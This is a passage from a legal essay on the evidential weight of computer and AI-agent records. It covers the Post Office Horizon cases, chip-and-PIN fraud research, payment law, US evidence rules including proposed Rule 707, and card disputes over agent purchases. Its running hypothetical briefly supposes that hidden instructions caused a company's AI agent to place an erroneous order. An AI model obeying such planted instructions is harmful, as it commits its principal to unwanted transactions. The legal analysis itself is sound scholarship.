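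The ordinary burden of proof can cause similar harm in civil cases. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He had no lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

### Reform in England

Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the presumption remains. The ministry asked for evidence on it in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed that the prosecution should bear the burden of proof and that scrutiny should depend on the technology. Complex probabilistic systems would get the most scrutiny, partly automated tools less, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least. Under this proposal, Alder's agent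 would get the most scrutiny and the clock on its mail server close to the least.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law. An amendment debated in February 2026 would have brought back section 69. Another, in March, would have abolished the presumption and admitted challenged computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The minister preferred to act through court rules, and the sponsor then withdrew the March amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, welcomed the minister's offer but said it left an "absurdity" in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer error without access to the system. Any new rule will have to address this problem.

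The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal court rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Members approved narrower amendments, on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay.

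The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost every modern case includes a text message, a phone record or a bank statement. Lord Arbuthnot answered that France, Germany and India have stricter tests and "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt". He took the comparison from a letter by the minister, and a sentence on each country is too little to show how strict its courts are in practice. Restoring section 69 might not have been enough, because the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 1993 that a store detective who knew the shop's tills could testify that they had worked properly. A Post Office manager could sincerely have given similar evidence about Horizon.

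### Chip and PIN: when the log is right about the wrong thing

Disputes over bank cards come closer to Alder's case, because they involve sound cryptography and a customer who denies a transaction. The customer of a chip-and-PIN card types a secret number, the PIN, and the chip calculates a code that the bank can check. When a customer complained about a withdrawal, banks often answered that their records showed the genuine chip and the correct PIN, so the customer must have made the withdrawal or been careless with the PIN. In *Job v Halifax* (2009), an English county court accepted such records against a man who disputed £2,100 in cash withdrawals.

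In *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), the Cambridge researchers Murdoch, Drimer, Anderson and Bond then showed how the records could mislead. They placed a small device between a stolen card and a shop's terminal. Whatever digits the thief typed, the device signalled to the terminal that the PIN was correct and let the card proceed as if the customer were signing on paper. The receipt read "Verified by PIN". Criminals in France used a similar method with about 40 stolen cards to make some 7,000 purchases.

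Another Cambridge group examined a bank's refusal to refund a Maltese customer for withdrawals in Mallorca. Each cash machine is supposed to send the card an unpredictable number, so that nobody can prepare the chip's answer in advance. In the customer's records, most of the digits stayed the same from one number to the next, and the rest counted upwards. A criminal with brief access to a card could have collected answers to future numbers and used them later, and the bank's log would have looked the same as for a genuine withdrawal. This weakness was visible in the raw data but would not have been in a summary reading "chip and PIN". Alder should therefore ask for the original signed data and not settle for a line such as "agent verified".

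European payment law has since reduced the weight of these records. Under Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. The recorded use of a card is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. But a bank can contract out of this article with business customers, so Alder should check its bank's terms before it lets an agent make payments.

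### American evidence rules

American federal courts make it easy to present machine records and leave most disputes about them for trial. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a record came from a process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification of a copy, usually by showing that its hash matches the original's. Birch's IT manager could certify the valve order under both rules without appearing in court, provided Alder got notice and a fair chance to object.

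The certificate establishes only that the record is what Birch says it is. Alder can still argue that the contents are wrong, that another rule excludes them, or that the order was a mistake. The order itself is not hearsay, because Birch offers it as the act that formed the contract, not to prove that what it says is true.

AI output that resembles an expert's opinion is more difficult. Suppose Alder's office manager asks an AI model to examine the agent's log, and it concludes that hidden instructions caused the order. A human expert would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. If the manager only presents the printout, that rule may not apply. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that such output might be admitted through Rule 902(13) or through a witness who just "pressed the button".

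The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to this kind of evidence. The committee received more than 70 written comments on the proposal, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commentators saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, to require notice and normally an expert, and to allow other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. It then held the draft back for more study.

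Its parent committee agreed in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Utah's legislature approved a state Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on 6 March 2026.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them in order to prove that it is true. Bellin would apply the same rule, with its existing exceptions, to what an AI system told them. According to Furman's report, hearsay law probably does not fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But Bellin's proposal would mainly make a party find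 an exception or better evidence, so it does not depend on cross-examination. For Alder, this would mean producing the e-mail and the test runs instead of the printout.

Forged records are a separate problem, which the committee also planned to study at its next meeting, according to Furman. For agents' messages, a sensible rule would require the challenger to produce some evidence of forgery before the other party had to prove the record authentic. Otherwise any losing party could demand expensive proof just by alleging that the record was a deepfake.

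### Card disputes over agent purchases

Many disputes over purchases by consumers' agents will never reach a court, because the buyer can ask their bank for a chargeback. The buyer's bank reverses the payment through the card network, and the seller's bank takes the money back from the seller. The seller can answer with evidence, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides the dispute.

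No separate body of law has developed for agent purchases, so the central issue is still whether the cardholder authorised the payment. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and the card issuer must prove that a disputed use was authorised. But use by somebody with actual, implied or apparent authority is not unauthorised. Under official guidance on debit cards, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends too much, unless the consumer had told the bank that the person was no longer authorised to use it.

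By analogy, a man whose AI assistant orders ten jackets instead of one has probably authorised the payment, however unwelcome it is. The analogy is imperfect because the rule refers to a "person", and software is not one, but treating the assistant as the man's own tool leads to the same result. The man would have a much stronger case for a refund if a thief had taken over the assistant.

Sellers' evidence also needs to change. Under one Visa procedure, a seller can answer a fraud claim by showing two older, undisputed purchases with the same card and matching details, including the internet address or device. This works when customers use their own laptops, but a matching address proves very little if thousands of people's assistants run on the same cloud servers. A signed mandate showing whether the customer authorized one jacket or ten would be far more informative. Sellers should keep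 any mandate they receive at least until the dispute period ends, often after about 120 days.

### How strong should a presumption be?

The case for strong presumptions is that they make small transactions safe. Suppose it would cost Birch €5,000 in experts' fees to prove that an order came from Alder. Birch might spend that to recover €40,000 but never to recover €4,000, so a dishonest buyer could avoid paying for ordinary orders by denying them all. A presumption of origin spares Birch the expense unless Alder has real evidence.

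A presumption can also reward the party it favours for having poor systems and staying silent. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson compared banks' liability for disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer bore the burden of proof. The American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud, which Anderson attributed to better incentives. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but his explanation fits the Horizon cases, which the Post Office could win without investigating its own software.

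The presumptions attached to a qualified seal or delivery service are less dangerous than the English presumption for two reasons. First, an audited third party issues the certificate or keeps the delivery record, so Birch does not benefit from a presumption that its own computer worked properly. Second, the presumption of origin puts the burden of proof on Alder, which has the logs of its key and its agent. Neither condition held in the Horizon cases, where the Post Office relied on its own system against people who could not inspect it.

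This supports a strong presumption for facts that an independent service observed, such as origin, integrity and time, but no presumption for conclusions that a party's own AI system drew from those facts. Even with that limit, small traders need some protection. A sole trader whose agent runs on a large supplier's platform may have no access to the platform's logs, and so no realistic way to prove that a thief used the key. The supplier should have to release those logs.

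The worst mismatch in the valve case is over whether the mistake was obvious, which Alder must prove with evidence that Birch holds. A court could correct this without any new presumption about computers. Once Alder proved that it had meant to buy 1,000 valves and had never ordered more, Birch would have to produce its sales agent's log or accept the inference that the agent had flagged the order. The companies could also deal with this in their framework agreement, for example by promising to keep agent logs for four years and hand over the relevant entries within 14 days of a dispute. A company that failed to do so would lose any presumption in its favour.
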